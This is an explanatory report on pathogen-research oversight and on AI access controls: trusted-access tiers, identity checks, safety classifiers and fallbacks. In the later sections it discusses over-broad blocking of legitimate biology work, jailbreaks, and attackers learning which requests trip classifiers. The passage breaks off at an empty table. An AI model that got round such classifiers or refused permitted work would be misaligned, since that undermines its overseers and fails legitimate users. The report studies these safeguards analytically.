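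A reported "release" is often less serious than the word suggests, because the term on the government's incident form, *APHIS/CDC Form 3*, covers a worker's exposure as well as an escape past the primary barriers. Judicial Watch, an advocacy group that obtained several of the yearly reports, quotes one that listed 193 causes. Of these, 138 were work with an agent outside a safety cabinet or other protective equipment, 22 were failures of protective clothing, and four were escaped animals. The most common kind of incident could happen in a hospital laboratory when someone opens a patient's sample before anyone knows what it contains.

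USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007) counted 83 reports of all kinds between February 2003 and December 2006, or about 21 a year. There were 232 in 2019 and 282 in 2024. Carelessness probably does not explain the whole thirteenfold rise, because the total also grows when people notice and report a larger share of incidents, even if safety stays the same. For the same reason, an institution with no reports may be very safe or may be failing to notice or report its incidents. In 2006, for example, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent, and the university did not tell CDC until a campaign group asked for its records the following year.

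The absence of illness in 2024 is only limited reassurance, because it is compatible with an infection risk of up to about 1% per release. If each reported release independently had a 1.1% chance of infecting someone, a year with 273 releases would produce three infections on average but would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. Adding the 219 releases of 2019, which also caused no illness, lowers the limit to about 0.6%. Neither figure accounts for infections that nobody noticed.

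Calculating a true accident rate would also require counting the hours people spend on risky work, which the yearly figures do not include. The figures also omit pathogens not on the list and all laboratories abroad, including the one in Beijing. They are most useful for finding common causes of accidents, such as work outside a cabinet, and least useful for estimating the chance of a very rare accident that starts an epidemic.

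Researchers with NIH funding must currently report significant problems with genetically engineered material within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. NIH (2026) has proposed a policy that would also cover natural pathogens and require reports of any suspected laboratory infection. If NIH adopts it, the number of reports could rise even if safety has not changed.

### How Asilomar matched containment to risk

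In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but the usual host for such DNA was a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if the host escaped carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus.

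About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of an experiment as closely as possible. The summary statement by Berg and his co-organisers described four grades of risk, from minimal to high, with stricter precautions for each. It also recommended "biological barriers", meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which would still offer protection if a worker broke the rules. The participants wanted to defer a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

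The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference knew that their estimates of the risks of recombinant DNA were partly guesswork, so they recommended strict rules at first and expected to revise them as they learned more. In 1976, NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. Evidence soon accumulated that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli survived poorly in the human gut. To test one of the worst fears, NIH commissioned an experiment in which researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments or moved them to low containment.

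Asilomar is the best example here of a restriction designed to be revised. Scientists could test cheaply and safely whether the main fear was justified, and NIH could change its guidelines without a new law. Critics object that the scientists were regulating themselves and set aside the question of deliberate misuse. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the pause because he thought it was needless. But research done after the letter helped show how small the danger was, and most experiments were delayed only briefly.

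The guidelines also influenced the biosafety levels. An older edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* notes that its four levels parallel those for recombinant DNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed to replace the guidelines with the broader policy on natural and engineered pathogens and remove "red tape for low-risk research".

### Experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous

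The rules for gain-of-function experiments are less settled. A gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and much of this work is harmless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), US policy has focused on altered pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

The dispute began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a stand-in for people in flu research. Both teams wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses should cause alarm. That December, a US government advisory board recommended that journals publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause on such work, which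 lasted a year. The board reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in full. Containment could not resolve this part of the dispute, because it does not stop information from leaving a laboratory. AI services that block some biology questions face the same problem.

In 2012 the government also began reviewing federally funded work on 15 listed agents. After the anthrax and smallpox incidents of 2014, it paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible.

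During the pause, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that a laboratory would start a pandemic. They used US records that implied about two infections for every 1,000 years of work in a level 3 laboratory, and assumed a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a transmissible flu strain would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that average records did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra barriers and vaccinated its staff, and he calculated a risk many orders of magnitude smaller. A better laboratory should have a lower rate, but he reached his figure by multiplying the effects of separate precautions, which is as misleading here as it would have been for the Goldsboro bomb.

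The pause ended in December 2017, when a new policy required a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services to weigh the risks and benefits of such experiments before they were funded. The panel could review only experiments that were sent to it. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them. Critics say it should also have reviewed NIH-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan, though NIH has denied that this work met the definition for review.

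In 2024 the Biden administration combined the earlier policies into a single, broader one, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that paused funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months. NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, although universities had already prepared to follow it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

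### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of organisms, but this policy can apply to any biological agent.

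If a project only might produce such an outcome, the researcher and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent that outcome. An outside federal body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency. If the work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that violates the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare harmless, which addresses the main weakness of the 2017 system.

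The ban applies only to federal funding, and the administration acknowledges that stopping all such research would need legislation. Purely computational work, including the design of new agents, remains eligible for that funding unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern".

The policy is also unclear about which research it bans. It is based on the premise that some research is never worth the risk, but a footnote to the ban calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm, without explaining how. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology fears the broad categories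 will hinder work on outbreaks.

Some of the projects already on hold suggest that the critics have a point. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 would stay paused for the time being, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. In its July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH said that flagged projects would remain paused until it had set its own requirements. The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November to issue guidance.

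The White House must review the policy at least every four years, which makes a bad rule harder to forget, but reviewers will still need evidence to write a better one. NIH could relax its recombinant DNA rules because researchers had tested the main danger they feared, using weakened bacteria and mice. Nobody can safely test whether an enhanced flu virus would cause a pandemic, so reviewers will have to rely much more on accident records and judgements about the research's value.

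## Who may use the most dangerous AI capabilities, and what must they prove?

Inspectors can visit a laboratory that holds a dangerous pathogen and vet its staff. An AI model, however, is a file that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run, so a developer that wants to control who uses it has to keep the file on its own servers.

Two large developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), now run trusted access programmes, which give verified users capabilities that the companies block for everyone else. The most developed programmes are for cybersecurity.

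### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) named the general approach in *Structured Access*. AI researchers had mostly been debating which models and code to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this was a poor way to control a dual-use tool, because no level of knowledge limits a user to beneficial uses. He gave the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose.

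A hosted model avoids this problem because people can use it without possessing it. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms. The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy. They include caps on requests, since someone with enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them.

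An early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with rules on how customers could use it. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses individually, including writing social media posts. It did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots, though one that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Because OpenAI hosted GPT-3, it could change the rules for customers at any time.

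That freedom is also the main objection to structured access, since a company with a commercial interest decides who can use the model. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also doubted that publishing a model would spread power more evenly. Everyone would be free to use it, but nobody would gain a say in how others used it, and people who already had power might benefit most. His example was handcuffs, which anyone can buy, though the police still make the arrests. This argument is persuasive for tools such as workplace surveillance, which employees can hardly use against their boss, but less persuasive for cybersecurity, where a volunteer who maintains a popular program is worse off if attackers have better tools.

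### Why a hosted model can treat users differently

When a request reaches a hosted model, the developer's server can identify the account, look up its permissions, apply the matching safeguards and keep a record. Two people with different permissions can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different results.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, sold under two names. Anyone may use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky parts of cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted users may use Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed.

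With an open-weight model, any such check would have to run on the user's computer, where the user can delete it. Researchers have tried to make deletion harder. Shevlane describes models that work properly only with a secret key, and others whose performance collapses if someone alters the weights. But a customer can pass on the key with the file. Shevlane calls control of local copies "an uphill struggle", although some products, such as self-driving cars, have to attempt it because they cannot depend on a constant internet connection.

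### Favouring the defenders

Structured access is a way to restrict users, but it does not determine which users to admit. For cybersecurity, a 2025 proposal for "differential access" would have developers consider how much a user could contribute to defence, as well as how dangerous the model is. Developers would assess a defender's maturity (its ability to use a powerful tool securely) and its criticality (how much other people depend on it).

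Their sample scheme had three tiers. Makers of operating systems and major security products would get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security companies and independent researchers could use it to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a software flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else would use the model with ordinary safeguards.

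Critical organisations are often not mature enough to be given such a model. A water company, for example, may have nobody who could operate it or keep its password safe. The advocates suggested reaching these organisations through their suppliers, because one improved product can protect thousands of customers. That works only if the customers install the improvement, which small utilities and hospitals are often slow to do. The most trusted defenders also become more attractive targets, since anyone who breaks into one may get the model too.

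### How organisations got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied something close to this idea in April 2026, when it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to roughly 50.

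It offered participants up to $100 million in credits. The credits were a significant part of the scheme because the model cost $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Without them, an open-source project that could not pay these prices would have gained little from permission to use the model.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join the project. Many worked in sectors largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, or supplied software to many other organisations. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but did not explain how it reached that figure. Each new partner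 also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

Choosing by criticality makes good use of a small number of places, because everyone who runs a widely used program benefits when its maker repairs it. But it favours organisations that own important code over researchers who look for flaws in other people's code. It also could not continue for long. The 200 or so partners Anthropic had admitted were at most about 0.1% of the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers it expected would need the most advanced tools. A company needs an application form to admit that many, because it cannot pick them all by discussion.

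A week later, Anthropic released the first Fable model to the public. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said that Mythos 5 would go first to Glasswing's members and then to others through a broader trusted access programme.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program existed by then, but it covered only Anthropic's less powerful models and had a single level of access. A security researcher wrote in AppSec Santa (2026) that their work was blocked one morning and they got approval that afternoon. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added Mythos. The tiers cover the same models but differ in the security work that the safeguards allow.

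The tiers reflect how the industry commonly divides its work. Defensive teams watch for attacks, study malicious software and repair flaws. Penetration testers and red teams break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
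| **Permitted work** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research on the most severe techniques |
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Evidence** | Proof of identity, or of the business; a description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
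| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Account security** | Multi-factor sign-in; access keys replaced weekly | Sign-in that resists phishing; company accounts and devices; limits on outgoing network traffic; background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| **Target review time** | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

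Access keys are strings of characters that let a customer's software use the model, so anyone who copies a key can use the model too. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will ban long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant sign-in, which a fake login page cannot capture.

The proof required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs only one item from a list, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, for instance with an independent audit certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

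Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, because most of its security staff need to defend the grid and have no reason to attack it.

Defense Access has the weakest checks on individual users. The organisation must prove that it is a real business and describe its work, but Anthropic does not ask for background checks on the organisation's staff. On the Team plan, a subscription for small groups, approval applies to every user in the organisation, including any who never do security work. Weaker checks seem a reasonable tradeoff for a two-day review if the permitted work is defensive, but confirming that a vulnerability is real can bring someone quite close to exploiting it.

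### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI took a similar course. AppSec Santa reports that on 30 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's verification programme began, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. OpenAI now calls its scheme Daybreak Trusted Access. The Blue tier is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and the Red tier is for advanced, authorised security assessments and vulnerability research. The tiers differ in which models have relaxed safeguards:

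| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

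Defenders with OpenAI's Blue approval can use its newest general models, but they get fewer refusals only on older ones. Anthropic instead gives its lowest tier access to Mythos 5.2 but limits the kind of work users can do with it. OpenAI's approach is easier to enforce because a server can identify a model more reliably than it can distinguish defensive from offensive work. But it is harder on individual researchers, who cannot apply for Red approval.

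Daybreak is also off by default. An administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects, and the user then switches it on for a request. Approved staff therefore keep the ordinary safeguards during routine work, consistent with the principle of least privilege.

Individual applicants must be adults with a paid account. According to OpenAI, they must also verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the user is present at sign-in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because OpenAI wants a secret that nobody can copy off the device. Organisations go through a separate process. Those approved for GPT-6 Cyber can use it through OpenAI's programming interface (API) only from approved network addresses, so a thief would need access to the customer's network as well as its API key.

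OpenAI considers, among other factors, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion puts differential access into practice, but it is vague enough that a rejected researcher would have trouble knowing what to improve. Support staff cannot overrule a failed identity verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process. After the error, it removed some individuals' Blue access and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of getting it back.

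### Biology programmes and Google

Approval for cybersecurity work does not cover biology. Anthropic's cyber programme keeps the biology safeguards in place at every tier, so a penetration tester with the highest clearance still cannot use Mythos for advanced work on viruses.

Biologists had to wait longer for a programme. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* stated that the Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, which left scientists in those fields with the weaker Opus models. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a scheme for the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company developed this scheme with the US government. Researchers can now apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's counterpart in biology is GPT-Rosalind.

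Deciding whom to admit is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show that a system's owner has agreed to a test, but influenza has no owner who could authorise research on it. An institution's registration to hold select agents would be useful evidence, since the government has already vetted registered institutions. But requiring registration would exclude most of the biologists who could benefit, because they work on cancer, crops or harmless bacteria and have never needed to register.

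Google has restricted access to some of its own AI. Shevlane mentions its Vision service, which could recognise only a fixed set of celebrities and was available only to some customers. In 2020 its subsidiary DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's predictions for the structures of coronavirus proteins but did not at first let biologists run the model. In 2025 Google offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental cybersecurity model, to selected organisations for research. This was closer to Glasswing's hand-picked membership than to a programme with published tiers. Google also takes part in Anthropic's schemes, as a launch partner in Glasswing and as a cloud provider through which approved customers can use Mythos.

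### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a three-year-old penetration-testing firm with six employees wants to use Mythos 5.2. It has no accreditation and no recent credit for discovering a flaw, so it has to use Anthropic's route for smaller firms.

1. **Proof of the business.** An administrator of the firm's account verifies their own identity and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The registration must be at least a year old.
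2. **Proof of the trade.** The firm points to public information about its services and shows that at least two testers hold certifications in offensive security. It adds a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
3. **Account security.** The firm attests that it meets the requirements for Red Team Access, including background checks and company-controlled devices.
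4. **Review.** Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but is currently taking longer. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that in the meantime.

The basic approval covers independent bug-hunting and internal use, which lets a testing firm use Mythos to write exploits and imitate real attackers' methods against its own systems. To test clients' systems, which is its main business, the firm needs a second approval to offer a "managed service". This takes about another week. The firm must explain who will operate the model and what clients will receive, and a named company officer must sign off. Even if Anthropic meets its target times for both approvals, the firm will wait about three weeks before it can use Mythos on a paid job.

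Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, and physical damage. A client that wants its interbank transfer system tested would need a firm with Specialized Access. Anthropic warns that the safeguards will sometimes block permitted work by mistake.

The firm can add staff without reapplying, but only people on the team it named in its application. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 users. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within it. A firm of six is unlikely to exceed the limit.

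The firm's clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. They receive a finished report that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic has checked the firm but not its clients, so if clients could type their own requests, a criminal could reach Mythos by hiring a respectable tester. The report may still describe exactly how the testers broke in, but it concerns the client's own system.

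The firm might prefer to sell software that does the testing automatically. Anthropic permits such products only for defensive work, and only if customers cannot direct the model. A product of this kind, called a narrow interface, runs a powerful model in the background and gives the user only one kind of output, such as a software patch. Anthropic sells one, Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. An attacker could also use such a list, so the product's safety depends largely on whether customers scan only their own code.

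OpenAI's rules might suit the firm better in one respect, because Daybreak users may test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. But they may not give customers access to Daybreak or build it into a customer-facing service. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that.

### What identity checks can establish

An identity check connects an account to a real person or business, so the developer can investigate misuse, cut off the user and make it harder for them to return under another name. This should deter a testing firm, which would lose its reputation and probably its clients if caught misusing the model. It will deter a foreign intelligence service much less, because a cancelled account gives its officers little to fear.

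Checking identities more carefully has diminishing returns. Suppose ten malicious people apply to a programme. Eight use false identities, and two are genuine security professionals. A check that catches three-quarters of the false identities leaves four malicious users, and a perfect check still leaves two.

Certificates and published discoveries of security flaws show that an applicant is good at breaking into computers, but not what the applicant intends to do with that skill. They are still worth asking for, because a professional record takes years to build and is hard to fake. People who have them can often do considerable damage already, so the model adds less to their abilities than to a novice's. This second argument weakens as models improve, because a fast system that runs continuously lets even an expert attack many more targets.

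The evidence is also about past work. A redacted contract shows that one client agreed to a test, but not that the owner of the next target has agreed. Anthropic can prohibit "any request with stated malicious intent", but a competent criminal will avoid this rule by not stating their intent.

An identity check also does not make the user's own computers secure. Malicious software already running on an approved tester's laptop could send requests after the tester signed in, even if the sign-in system were perfect. Both companies add separate requirements for securing users' computers and can enforce some of them. Anthropic's developer platform shuts off workspaces that break its rules on access keys, and OpenAI can confirm the model of a security key when someone registers it. But Anthropic relies on applicants to attest that they run background checks and control their devices.

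Outsiders have already used Mythos without authorisation, and the risk of unauthorised use grows with the number of users. If each account had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts were unrelated, a team of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance of losing at least one, and a team of 75 about 7%. A hundred teams of 75 would lose seven or eight accounts a year on average. Limits on team size therefore protect each customer better than they protect the programme as a whole, which becomes easier to penetrate as it admits more defenders.

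Accountability also depends on noticing misuse while records of it still exist. Anthropic normally requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so evidence of an attack may be gone if the victim discovers it two months later. Some customers in the cyber programme are exempt even from this requirement. They may have good reasons, since a security firm's requests can reveal its clients' weaknesses, but the exemption makes misuse by an insider or a thief harder to trace. Both companies therefore still screen requests from people they have approved.

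## How does an AI service decide which requests to answer?

Most people who use an AI model have never applied to a verification programme, so the developer knows little about them beyond what they type and has to sort their requests mainly by content. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which differ only in their safeguards, show how this works.

The public version soon followed the restricted one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released such a model to everybody less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for one. Anthropic said it had spent those months improving the safeguards, the most important of which are safety classifiers.

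### From request to answer

A safety classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests to an AI model, or its answers, for signs of misuse. Anthropic's classifiers are AI models too, but smaller than the one they protect. On Fable they look for risky work in cybersecurity, risky work in biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. A request passes through these steps:

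1. The classifiers check the request. If they find nothing, Fable starts to answer.
2. They also check what Fable produces, so an innocent-looking question that leads to a dangerous answer can still trigger a block.
3. If a classifier fires, the service sends the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. In November 2026, this was Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.
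4. The service tells the user about the switch.

Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. When Fable 5 came out, those who had not done so got only a refusal.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes sense because Anthropic is mainly worried about what Fable adds to the tools criminals already have. Anyone can use Opus 4.8, so an attacker gains nothing by being sent to it, and a legitimate user still gets an answer.

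How well a fallback model answers depends on the question. The model-testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports a score of 93% when Opus 4.8, the fallback, answered the questions that Fable refused, and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 must have answered more than a third of the test correctly. Exam questions make the fallback look better than it is, though, because older models can already answer most of them. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, but only 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

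Users can allow for a weaker answer only if they know they have received one. Anthropic originally planned not to tell users about some of the switches from Fable to another model, but it backed down after researchers protested, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Keeping the switches secret would have made it harder for attackers to learn which requests trigger the classifier. But an honest researcher might have concluded that Fable was bad at a problem when another model had answered it.

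### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Anthropic has published the categories that it trained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
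| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, analysing logs, repairing known flaws | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The boundary between the two dual-use categories moves as other companies' models improve. Once a widely available model can find a type of flaw, blocking Fable from finding it hinders defenders without doing much to stop attackers.

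High-risk dual use is the hardest category to judge by content. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words, but only the tester has the target owner's permission. A classifier cannot verify that permission from the conversation, so Fable blocks such work by default, and Anthropic's verification programmes give access to people who need it.

### The safety margin

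Anthropic also blocks many requests that it expects to be harmless. Requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. Classifiers make mistakes, so some harmful requests would get through if a developer started blocking exactly where the risk begins. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore starts blocking closer to the harmless end. The requests between where blocking starts and where the risk begins form the "safety margin", which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

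The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to do what its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if the margin is wide, that behaviour is often one that was probably harmless anyway. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would defeat the margin altogether. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make them take so much time and effort that it can notice them before anyone uses them widely.

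Blocking a jailbreak can increase false positives. Before restoring Fable 5 after its suspension in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a jailbreak that outside researchers had reported. The classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic can't calculate a similar figure for techniques that nobody has reported.

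### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

The rarer harmful requests are, the more legitimate requests a classifier blocks for each harmful one. Suppose that only 10 out of a million requests are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- Harmful requests blocked: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Legitimate requests blocked: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

The classifier blocks about 500 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Catching every harmful request would hardly change this ratio, but halving the share of legitimate requests it flags would halve the ratio. To reach one to one, the classifier would have to flag at most about one in 100,000 legitimate requests.

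These blocks are still worthwhile if letting a harmful request through does more than about 500 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one. Helping someone make a biological weapon surely exceeds that ratio, but helping someone scan a public website may not. A fallback reduces the damage from each false positive, so a developer that offers one can justify a stricter classifier than a developer that simply refuses.

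The ratio does not show whose legitimate requests are blocked. If 2,000 of the million requests were about viruses, and these included all 10 harmful ones, the developer could block the whole subject. That would stop all 10 harmful requests and 1,990 legitimate ones, or 199 for each harmful one, which is a better ratio than the classifier achieved. But virologists could no longer use the model for anything in their field, while most other users would never notice.

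### Blocking almost all biology

Anthropic did something similar when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, it redirected almost all biology questions and most chemistry questions.

Anthropic gave two reasons. It was concerned that well-resourced groups would use its models for highly risky research, and the models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they outperformed specialised protein models. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

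Harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic said waiting for a classifier that could make such distinctions would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months.

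The safeguards seemed to affect few people overall. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests affected was probably lower. If the average session had 20 requests and each affected session had one fallback, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would affect only 0.25% of requests. But the rate varied widely between users, since a programmer might never see a fallback and a biologist might see one in every session.

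Fallback and refusal rates were much higher in outside tests because those tests contained more science than ordinary use does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and refusals on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

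Biologists had good reason to object. The announcement of Fable 5 said that Mythos 5 had made parts of Anthropic's drug design work about ten times faster, but the public version would not do that work. Pharmaphorum reports that Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the policy on social media: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." The block also covered questions with no plausible connection to weapons. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, Mowshowitz called the range of affected biology questions "(sometimes comically) broad".

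In August, Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to allow and what to catch, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from these rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

The change mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and health professionals doing clinical work. It helped professional researchers much less because Fable 5 still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic repeated the 85% figure in its Fable 5.1 announcement, describing it as a fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

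### Fewer false positives

The next two versions of Fable brought further reductions. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's early testing, as reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Change | Reported reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
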